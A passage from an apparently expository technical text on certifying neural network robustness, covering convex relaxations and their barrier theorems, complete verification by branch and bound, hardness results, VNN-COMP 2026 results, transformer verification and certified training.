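These three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over that range (its convex hull). No convex relaxation that treats the ReLU as a function of the single number $a$ can be tighter. A stable neuron needs no relaxation because its ReLU is a straight line over its range.

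With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the upper line is $c \le (a+1)/2$, so

$$f = x_2 + c \;\le\; x_2 + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 1}{2} \;\le\; 1.5$$

The bound is tighter than the interval bound because half of $x_2$ now cancels. The remaining error arises at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where $a = 0$ and the true value of $c$ is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 0.5.

The triangle relaxation loses relations among the ReLUs of one layer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) illustrate this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* with a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is always zero. If $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, the triangle allows one copy to be 0.5 and the other to be 0 at $x = 0$, so the computed output ranges from −0.5 to 0.5.

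The triangles of a whole network form a linear program, which minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Solvers handle one such program efficiently. But each unstable neuron's triangle depends on its bounds $l$ and $u$, and finding the tightest values takes two more linear programs per neuron, solved layer by layer. A practical network may have millions of neurons, so few people solve the full problem.

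### Linear bound propagation

CROWN and DeepPoly avoid the linear programs by keeping one linear lower bound for each ReLU instead of two. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which also handles smooth alternatives to the ReLU such as the sigmoid. DeepPoly is mathematically the same as CROWN, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*.

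To bound an output from above, the verifier starts at the last layer, where the output is a linear function of the ReLUs. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and repeating the step back to the input gives a linear function of the pixels. To find that function's largest value over a box, the verifier sets each pixel to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom otherwise. Each bound takes one backward pass of matrix products. The same procedure supplies the $l$ and $u$ that each unstable neuron needs.

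For the example, the calculation is the same as for the triangle and again gives 1.5, because only the upper line matters. The cost of dropping a lower line appears if a later layer subtracts the average of the inputs. The output becomes

$$\max(x_1, x_2) - \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \frac{a}{2}$$

which is half the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and so never falls below zero. The triangle proves this, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ is at least 0 and at least $a$. With the line 0 alone the bound is $-a/2$, and with the line $a$ alone it is $a/2$. Both can be as low as −0.5.

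A sloping line $\lambda a$ is also a valid lower bound for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and in this case $\lambda = 1/2$ gives the exact answer. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, treat the slope as a setting that the verifier can tune. Tuning brings the fast method's bound closer to that of the triangle's linear program but can't make it tighter than the triangles allow.

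### Semidefinite relaxation

Another way to describe a ReLU uses products instead of lines. The value $c$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ exactly when

$$c \ge 0, \qquad c \ge a, \qquad c\,(c - a) = 0$$

since the last condition forces $c$ to be either 0 or $a$. Similarly, $x$ lies between 0 and 1 exactly when $x(1-x) \ge 0$. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, built a relaxation from conditions of this kind. It introduces a new variable for every product of two quantities and arranges these variables in a matrix. Real products always form a positive semidefinite matrix, and the relaxation requires only that, which keeps the problem convex.

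In effect, the conditions need to hold only on average over a random mixture of inputs. For the max network, an even mixture of $(1.207, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1.207)$ is one example. Neither point is in the unit square, but $x(1-x)$ is −0.25 when $x = 1.207$ and 0.25 when $x = 0.5$, so it averages zero and the mixture satisfies the relaxation. The network outputs 1.207 at both points. No permitted mixture has a higher average output, so the basic form of this relaxation gives a bound of $(1+\sqrt{2})/2 \approx 1.207$, which is better than the triangle bound but not exact.

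The relaxation tracks the product of every pair of neurons' values but drops the requirement that all the products come from a single input. Raghunathan and colleagues found it tighter than earlier relaxations, and it gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without regard to it. It is hard to scale because the solver must keep the whole matrix of products positive semidefinite, and with 10,000 neurons that matrix has about 50 million distinct entries.

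### Relaxing several neurons together

The exact bound for the example takes one more inequality. Because $x_1 \le 1$, the value $a = x_1 - x_2$ is at most $1 - x_2$, and so is 0. Therefore

$$c = \max(0, a) \le 1 - x_2, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f = x_2 + c \le 1$$

The triangle cannot include this inequality, because it relates $c$ to $x_2$ as well as to $a$. In a network arranged strictly in layers, a second neuron carries $x_2$ past the ReLU, so the inequality relates two neurons of the same layer. A multi-neuron relaxation computes the convex hull of the values that such a group can take together. Any linear inequality that holds for all these values also holds throughout their convex hull, so the bound of 1 follows.

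The result depends on which neurons are grouped. The first method of this kind, k-ReLU, groups only unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues point out that the max network has just one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle and gives 1.5 whatever the group size. A relaxation can also obtain the missing inequality while treating one ReLU at a time, if it writes the ReLU's upper bounds in terms of $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately instead of their difference. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this idea, and the fast version of its method verified more than any method limited to triangles could. Below, "single-neuron relaxation" means one that treats each ReLU as a function of a single number.

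Bounding $k$ ReLUs jointly takes a lot of computation because they can be on or off in up to $2^k$ combinations, and the convex hull has to cover them all. Verifiers therefore use small groups of neurons, or only a few groups. Shmuel and Katz compute joint bounds only for neurons that look likely to cause the most slack, and use single-neuron bounds for the rest. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on networks that classify handwritten digits, in 17% less time.

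### What the best single-neuron relaxation misses

Until 2019, it was unclear whether fast verifiers gave loose bounds because they took shortcuts or because the triangle relaxation itself was too loose. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) settled this by solving the linear programs for every neuron exactly, without the shortcuts. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

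The table shows results for handwritten digits on networks with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The complete verifier had a one-hour time limit, so in most rows it could only narrow the true error to a range. The last two columns give upper bounds on the error, one from solving the triangle relaxation exactly and the other from a fast approximate method.

| Training | Radius ε | Error the attack found | True error | Best triangle bound | Fast bound |
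|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network at a radius of 0.1, at least 65.6% of the images are provably robust and correctly classified, but the best possible triangle bound certifies only 38.4%. This gap of more than 27 percentage points comes from the relaxation itself, so no better way of solving it can close the gap. Solving the relaxation exactly instead of using the fast method raises the certified share by about 10 points, but requires an enormous amount of computation.

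Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest distance at which PGD found an adversarial example. On digits, that distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The comparison used only ten images, and some of the gap may be due to PGD missing closer adversarial examples.

A popular alternative is to solve the Lagrangian dual of the problem, which turns the constraints into penalties and searches for the best penalty weights. Salman and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, the best dual bound equals the best triangle bound, even when the dual is solved without relaxing the ReLUs. They named this common limit the convex relaxation barrier.

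In the last row of the table, the triangle bound was within three points of the truth, which fits Tjeng and colleagues' observation about networks trained to be easy to certify. A loose relaxation is therefore less of an obstacle for someone who can choose the network than for someone who must verify an existing one, and work on training for certification has exploited this.

### A function the triangle cannot bound exactly

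Some networks are easier to bound than others, but some functions have no network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. Baader and colleagues call a relaxation precise for a network if it gives the exact smallest and largest outputs on every box of inputs. They proved that, even for a function as simple as $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the triangle relaxation is not precise for any finite ReLU network that computes it, whatever the network's depth and width.

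The proof works by zooming in. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces, so somewhere on the line $x_1 = x_2$ there is a small square in which every ReLU either switches exactly on that line or does not switch at all. Baader and colleagues show that, inside this square, a network of the form

$$b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

computes the same function, and that its triangle bounds are at least as tight as those of the original. But the values of the maximum leave only one possible choice of weights, which gives the familiar $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. On a square of side $s$, the bound for that network is too high by $s/2$. The original network's bound must be at least as far off, so extra neurons and layers don't help.

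The failure is surprising because the maximum never decreases when an input grows, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range there. With only one input, however, the triangle relaxation can be precise for every convex piecewise linear function, given a suitable network, whereas interval bounds fail even on the absolute value.

The theorem concerns only exact bounds, and in principle the error can be made as small as one likes. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a bounded region, and any error $\epsilon > 0$, some ReLU network approximates the function in such a way that even interval bounds on the network's output are within $\epsilon$ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box. Such a network may be very large, and training may not find it.

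The phrase "every box" also matters. On the unit square alone, it is easy to make the bound exact by adding a layer that cuts off anything above 1:

$$g = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - f)$$

Interval arithmetic bounds $f$ between 0 and 2, so $1 - f$ lies between −1 and 1, its ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and so does $g$. The added cut at 1 does not tighten the bound on smaller boxes. If both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the triangle relaxation bounds $f$ above by 0.75, which is already below 1, but the true maximum is 0.5.

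### The barrier for every convex relaxation

Multi-neuron relaxations handle the max network exactly, but Mao and colleagues proved that even an idealized version cannot handle every network exactly. Their idealized relaxation takes all the neurons in a layer together and always computes the exact convex hull of the layer's inputs and outputs, so no practical method that works one layer at a time can be tighter.

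Their counterexample has two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first part of the network computes

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5)$$

and the second part, which needs four more ReLUs, computes

$$f = |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$$

The output measures how far $(u_1, u_2)$ is from the point $(1, 1)$. If both $u_1$ and $u_2$ are positive, they sum to $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1, so the output, $2 - (u_1 + u_2)$, is at least 1. If one of them is zero, its term alone adds 1 to the output. The true minimum is therefore 1.

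The convex hull contains points that the network cannot produce. The input $(-1, -1)$ gives $(u_1, u_2) = (2, 0)$ and the input $(-1, 1)$ gives $(0, 2)$. A convex relaxation that contains both points must also contain their midpoint, $(1, 1)$, even though the input halfway between the two inputs, $(-1, 0)$, gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. The second part of the network maps $(1, 1)$ to 0, so the relaxed lower bound is at most 0.

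The later layers cannot undo this loss, because the relaxation links each layer only to its neighbours, and a sound relaxation of the second part must cover every point it receives from the first. The hull is already exact, so the loss comes from requiring the set between the two parts to be convex.

Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes the error arbitrarily large, but it widens the true range of outputs too. Mao and colleagues therefore use a different construction to prove that the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to that range.

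One remedy is to treat several layers together. A relaxation that covered all of this small network would find the exact minimum, because it would not need a convex set in the middle. Mao and colleagues make this remedy fail by inserting identity layers, which pass on $u_1$ and $u_2$ unchanged, between the two parts. This makes the network deeper without changing its function.

Suppose a relaxation handles 90% of a network's layers jointly. Mao and colleagues count linear steps and ReLU steps as separate layers, so the original network has five. With 55 identity layers it has 60, and the relaxation covers 54 consecutive layers at a time. No stretch of 54 layers reaches from the first part to the second, so the relaxation can link the two parts only through a convex set of values for $(u_1, u_2)$. This set again includes $(1, 1)$, so the lower bound is again at most 0. The same construction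 works for any fixed fraction below 100%, but higher fractions require more identity layers.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the barrier extends beyond single neurons, and they call it the universal convex barrier. Versions of the result also hold for common smooth alternatives to the ReLU. They checked their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof.

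Only a relaxation of the network's full depth avoids this limit. That is not practical, because finding the tightest convex relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* observes.

The theorem is about the worst network and doesn't show how large the error is on a typical one. The padded networks are also artificial. A verifier that first merged redundant layers would remove the identity layers and undo this construction. The theorem covers relaxations that use the layers as given. However, the five-layer counterexample doesn't depend on padding, and its weights are ordinary.

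### An exact network that nobody can build in advance

Mao and colleagues also have a positive result. For any network $f$ and any one convex input set bounded by flat faces, such as a box, there is another network that computes the same function on that set and that the idealized one-layer relaxation bounds exactly. To build it for a network with a single output, let $m$ and $n$ be the true smallest and largest outputs of $f$ on the set, and pass each output $y$ through

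$$\mathrm{clip}(y) = m + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - m) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - n)$$

Clipping $y$ to the range $[m, n]$ raises it to $m$ if it is lower, reduces it to $n$ if it is higher, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The network's actual outputs always lie in this range, so clipping does not change the function the network computes.

The relaxation of $f$ may be as loose as before and allow values of $y$ far outside the range. But for every real $y$, the difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and $n - m$. These bounds are linear, so they also hold on the joint convex hull, and the relaxed output lies between $m$ and $n$. In the counterexample above, $m = 1$, so the clip would raise the faulty bound from 0 to 1.

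The construction is useless as a verification method because it requires $m$ and $n$, the numbers that the verifier is supposed to find. A wrong guess would change the function. For example, a clip at 1.2 would raise a true output of 1 to 1.2 and seem to prove a false property. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the transformation isn't practical, but they take the result as evidence about what networks can express, since it shows that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by a network that a joint relaxation can bound exactly on the given set.

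They also claim that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve this, citing the theorem about the maximum. But in that theorem Baader and colleagues require one network to be exact on every box, while the clipped network is exact only on the set it was built for. For a single known set, the cut-off $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - f)$ already made the maximum exact under plain intervals, and a pair of nested ReLUs does the same for any other function.

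Joint relaxation has an advantage on networks with one hidden layer, including the max network, because it is exact there on every box. For deeper networks, a relaxation is incomplete on its own because of the universal barrier. Mao and colleagues conclude that a complete verifier can use relaxations only as a subroutine, as leading verifiers do when they split the input set into cases and bound each one separately.

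## Exact verification by search

A relaxation loses accuracy at unstable neurons. A complete verifier removes this loss by treating the on and off states of each of these neurons as separate cases. It keeps splitting until it has proved the property in every case or found an input that breaks it.

### A finite number of linear cases

An activation pattern specifies which of a network's ReLUs are on and which are off. The network is linear on the region of inputs that produce a given pattern. This region has flat faces because each ReLU adds one linear inequality, which requires the value entering it to be either at least zero or at most zero. If the perturbation set also has flat faces, as a box does, finding the smallest margin in the region is a linear program, so a solver can compute that margin exactly.

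With $k$ unstable neurons there are at most $2^k$ activation patterns, so a program that checks them all must end with a proof or a counterexample. This holds for every ReLU network, regardless of its training or how loose its relaxation is.

The max network from the previous section, $f = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, has one unstable neuron and therefore two cases, which meet along the line $x_1 = x_2$:

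$$x_1 \ge x_2:\quad f = x_2 + (x_1 - x_2) = x_1 \le 1$$

$$x_1 \le x_2:\quad f = x_2 + 0 = x_2 \le 1$$

The larger of the two bounds is 1, which is exact, whereas the triangle relaxation gave 1.5. A single split gives the exact answer on every box, which the triangle relaxation cannot do for any ReLU network that computes the maximum.

$2^k$ can greatly overstate the work when a network has few inputs. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. These 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than $2^{100}$, which is about $10^{30}$. The number of possible regions rises steeply with the number of inputs, so image classifiers benefit much less.

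### Reluplex and satisfiability solving

Satisfiability solvers search for values that meet a list of constraints. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted one to neural networks in *Reluplex*. Their program searches for a violation of the property being checked, and if it shows that none exists, the property holds.

Suppose the specification requires the output of the max network to stay below 1.2. A violation would have to satisfy

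$$0 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1, \qquad a = x_1 - x_2, \qquad x_2 + c \ge 1.2, \qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$$

Reluplex first relaxes the last condition to $c \ge 0$ and looks for a solution with the simplex method, a standard technique for linear constraints. It might find $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, $a = 0$ and $c = 0.2$. This breaks the ReLU condition, since $c$ should be 0. Lowering $c$ to 0 would bring the output below 1.2. Raising $a$ to 0.2 means lowering $x_2$ to 0.8, and then $c$ has to rise to 0.4 to keep the output high enough. After several failed repairs of the same ReLU, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. The output is $x_1$ when the ReLU is on and $x_2$ when it is off. Neither can reach 1.2, so the property holds.

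Postponing splits saves time because many ReLUs never need one. Later solvers, such as NeuralSAT and Reluplex's successor Marabou, save more time by recording combinations of ReLU states that turn out to be impossible. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ can never both be positive. Once a solver has recorded this, it can skip every later case in which both are positive.

### The mixed-integer encoding

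Another approach is to hand the whole problem to a general-purpose optimizer. Tjeng and colleagues obtained the exact error rates for handwritten digits in this way. For each unstable neuron with input $a$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ and output $c$, they add a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$c \ge 0, \qquad c \ge a, \qquad c \le u\,\delta, \qquad c \le a - l\,(1 - \delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}$$

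If $\delta = 1$, the last inequality becomes $c \le a$, so $c = a$ and the neuron is on. If $\delta = 0$, the third becomes $c \le 0$, so $c = 0$ and the neuron is off. Together with the linear layers, these constraints describe the network exactly, and minimizing the margin subject to them gives the true worst case.

The optimizer begins by letting $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating $\delta$ from the two upper bounds then gives

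$$c \le \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}$$

which is the sloping side of the triangle relaxation. A mixed-integer solver therefore starts from the triangle bound and improves on it by fixing one $\delta$ at a time. Tighter values of $l$ and $u$ give it a better start and may show that some neurons are stable and need no $\delta$ at all.

Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, found that solving times for this encoding grew exponentially with the number of these variables. They encode a ReLU exactly without these variables by writing its input as $a = p - q$ and its output as $c = p$, where $p$ and $q$ are nonnegative and $pq = 0$. The condition $pq = 0$ makes the problem nonconvex, so their solver may stop at a point that isn't the worst case. But every point that meets the constraints corresponds to a real run of the network, so any such point with a negative margin is a counterexample. To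 prove robustness, they still need lower bounds from a relaxation.

### Branch and bound

Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers both alternate between splitting cases and ruling them out. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, treat the leading complete verifiers as versions of one algorithm, branch and bound, which starts with the whole perturbation set as a single case and repeats four steps:

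1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin with a relaxation.
2. If the bound is positive, the property holds throughout that case, so drop it.
3. Otherwise, find the input at which the bound is lowest and run the real network on it. If the margin there is zero or negative, stop and report a counterexample.
4. If the network passes, choose an unstable neuron and replace the case with two new ones, in which that neuron is on or off.

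If the list of cases runs out, the property holds. The method is fast when it can drop cases early. In a network with 300 unstable neurons, a case dropped after ten splits may represent up to $2^{290}$ activation patterns.

The bound has to take each split into account. The previous section used the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - a/2$, where $a = x_1 - x_2$, whose output never falls below zero. In the case $a \ge 0$, the output is $a/2$. If the verifier minimizes $a/2$ over the whole square, it still gets −0.5, because it has forgotten that $a$ is not negative in this case. A method called β-CROWN restores that information with a penalty term. For any $\beta \ge 0$,

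$$\frac{a}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{a}{2} - \beta a \qquad \text{whenever } a \ge 0$$

and $\beta = 1/2$ makes the right side zero everywhere, which is the exact bound. In the other case, where $a \le 0$, adding $\beta a$ to $-a/2$ works in the same way. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes these penalties together with the slopes of the ReLUs' lower lines, which are the α in its name. A graphics processor can do this for many cases at once, without a linear-programming solver.

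Choosing the right neuron to split matters a great deal because each additional split along every path doubles the number of cases, so 20 splits lead to about a million cases and 30 to about a billion. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, show why the neuron with the widest range is not always the best choice. Suppose one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4, and the relaxation fails at a point where these inputs are 8 and 0. The relaxation's upper line is then 1 too high for the first neuron and 2 too high for the second. If both neurons have the same influence on the output, splitting the narrower one removes twice as much error at that point.

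Davis and colleagues instead try several splits in advance and compare the results. One of their scoring rules counts how many other neurons become stable on each side, $p$ and $q$, and computes $pq/(p+q+1)$. A split that stabilizes five neurons on each side scores 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8 and would leave one of the new cases almost as hard as before. They tested this lookahead in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN and report solving up to 57% more instances.

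A verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the neurons. This works well for a controller with five inputs, but for a small colour photograph, halving the range of every pixel value once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes.

### Why no method can always be fast

These improvements postpone exponential growth, but probably nothing can eliminate it. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP contains the problems where a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes" answer. For a network, the evidence can be an activation pattern, since a linear program can then find a counterexample with that pattern if one exists. "Complete" here means at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A method that always solved this problem quickly could be used to solve them all quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

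The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. A version of the translation needs only one hidden layer. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let each input vary between 0 and 1. For the clause above, the network has the neuron

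$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big)$$

which is 1 if an assignment breaks the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. The inputs may also take values in between, such as 0.5, so the network has two further neurons for each variable, which compute

$$t_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$$

This is the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The margin is the sum of all the clause neurons and all the $t_i$.

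If an assignment satisfies the formula, the margin there is zero, which counts as a violation. If no assignment does, the margin is at least 1 everywhere. Let $T$ be the sum of the $t_i$ at some input. Rounding every $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that fails at least one clause, and that clause's neuron equals 1 there. Moving back to the original input can lower that neuron by at most $T$, but the $t_i$ add $T$ to the margin, so the total is still at least 1. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. So would a method that estimated the smallest margin with an error below 0.5, so accepting an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty.

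*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and very simple specifications. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied the distance to the nearest adversarial example, measured as the sum of all the changes to the input. They proved that no fast algorithm can always estimate this distance to within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. For 10,000 neurons, this factor is about 9.

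Strictly, only the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, although papers on verification often apply the term to the whole problem. Proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment. A counterexample is always short and easy to check, but a proof of robustness may not be. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe, some robust networks will have only extremely long proofs in any proof system that a computer can check quickly. This applies whether someone finds the proof by search or by insight into the network.

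Verification can be harder still for quantized networks, which use rounded numbers. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that verifying networks with integer arithmetic is PSPACE-hard if the specification is written in a compact notation for operations on bits. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger. For ordinary specifications and a fixed word size such as 8 bits, however, the search remains in NP, because running the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample.

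### Whether trained networks are hard

These theorems concern the worst network, and the networks people train may be much easier to verify. The broadest evidence on trained networks comes from the annual verification contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 instances in the main track. Each instance is a network, a specification and a time limit, and each tool ran on a single rented machine. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points.

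The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | About 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
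| Photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The aircraft networks are the clearest sign that exact verification doesn't always take as long as it could in the worst case. Each has 300 ReLUs, which would allow about $10^{90}$ activation patterns. When Katz and colleagues first tried to verify them, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances in under two minutes each, most of them in seconds.

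Ladner and colleagues describe networks built from 100 3-SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved them all. Two others, NNV and n2v, found an assignment for every satisfiable formula but could not prove any of the others unsatisfiable. Their results illustrate how much harder it can be in practice to prove that no counterexample exists than to find one.

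The largest network in the contest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. This result may not carry over to other properties or networks of this size, because difficulty depends more on the number of unstable neurons and how they interact than on the number of parameters. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's neurons stable. The ReluSplitter benchmark tests the effect of unstable neurons by rewriting networks so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function the network computes. PyRAT, which placed third overall, solved 94 of the 120 ReluSplitter instances, while the top two tools solved all of them.

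The overall figure of 94% also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Almost a third of the instances come from the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. Participants voted on which benchmarks to include and could tune their tools to them in advance. However, the two photograph benchmarks in the middle of the table exclude images that a simple relaxation can certify, so complete search looks less successful there than it would on a random sample.

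SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs an attack, tries to prove the property with a relaxation, and stops if neither works, without searching further. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. The comparison exaggerates what search adds, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and did not produce results on every benchmark. Even so, it suggests that complete search matters mainly for proofs and that simple attacks find most of the counterexamples in these benchmarks.

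The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances and scored 2,278.6 points, well ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers say may be new. AI tools can already produce a verifier that nearly matches one refined over years, but this doesn't change how the computation needed for verification grows.

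### Transformers

The argument for complete search does not fully cover transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers use attention, which computes a weight for each pair of positions in the input and uses these weights to combine information. To compute the weights, the network multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then applies a smooth function called softmax. A transformer is therefore not piecewise linear, so a search has no finite list of linear cases to check.

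For the product $xy$, with $x$ and $y$ both between −1 and 1, the best convex lower bound at $x = y = 0$ is −1, although the product there is 0. Splitting both ranges in half gives four smaller squares, on which the largest error is 1/4. More splits shrink the error further, whereas one split removes a ReLU's error entirely. A verifier that keeps splitting can eventually settle any fixed-length input whose smallest margin is clearly positive or negative, but it may run forever if that margin is exactly zero. Tighter bounds can also reduce the error. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose adjustable linear bounds for the products in attention to make verification more precise.

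In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a given transformer accepts at least one input. Their proof applies to the kind of transformer that theorists usually study, which computes with unlimited precision and takes inputs of any length. With a fixed number of bits for each value, the problem becomes decidable, but some versions are NEXPTIME-hard, which rules out a fast algorithm even if every problem in NP had one. The undecidability result does not apply to local robustness around a single sentence or image, because the input length is then fixed.

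In practice, even very small transformers remain difficult to verify. The contest's vision transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and each pixel could change by at most 1/255, but they account for 77 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. Ladner and colleagues note that this benchmark may not expose unsound proofs, because its designers removed nearly all the images for which an attack had found a counterexample. ACT's result therefore needs independent confirmation.

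Researchers usually give up completeness for larger models, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) observes. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen, who also work on NeuralSAT, propose a way to represent sets of values in large GPT models. Memory is also an obstacle, because standard tools keep the network's weights and the coefficients of its relaxation on a single processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two methods from large-model training to spread this data across several processors.

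*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method aims to show that small changes to the model's internal representation of the text do not alter its choice of next word, or part of a word. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. However, it relies on multiplying its estimated error by a safety factor of 2, chosen because it produced no wrong certificates in the tests. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%, but some certificates in the tests were wrong. A factor chosen by experiment may still fail on an untested input, so these results lack the proof that a sound verifier provides.

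## Training networks to be easy to certify

A verifier normally has to handle whatever unstable neurons a finished network contains. Developers who control training can also change the network. Many networks classify a dataset about equally well, and certified training searches for one whose robustness is easy to prove.

Training a network for certification can greatly increase the share of its predictions that a verifier can certify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same convolutional architecture, CNN7, by several methods. After adversarial training at a radius of 2/255, it classified 72.41% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, but a complete verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten. After the best certified training, the same verifier certified 64.41% of the test set.

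### An upper bound as the loss

Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training replaces it with an upper bound, which a relaxation supplies:

$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\text{relaxation}}$$

Reducing the right side far enough forces the middle down, whereas reducing the left side does not. Once the right side falls below $\log 2$, the image has a certificate.

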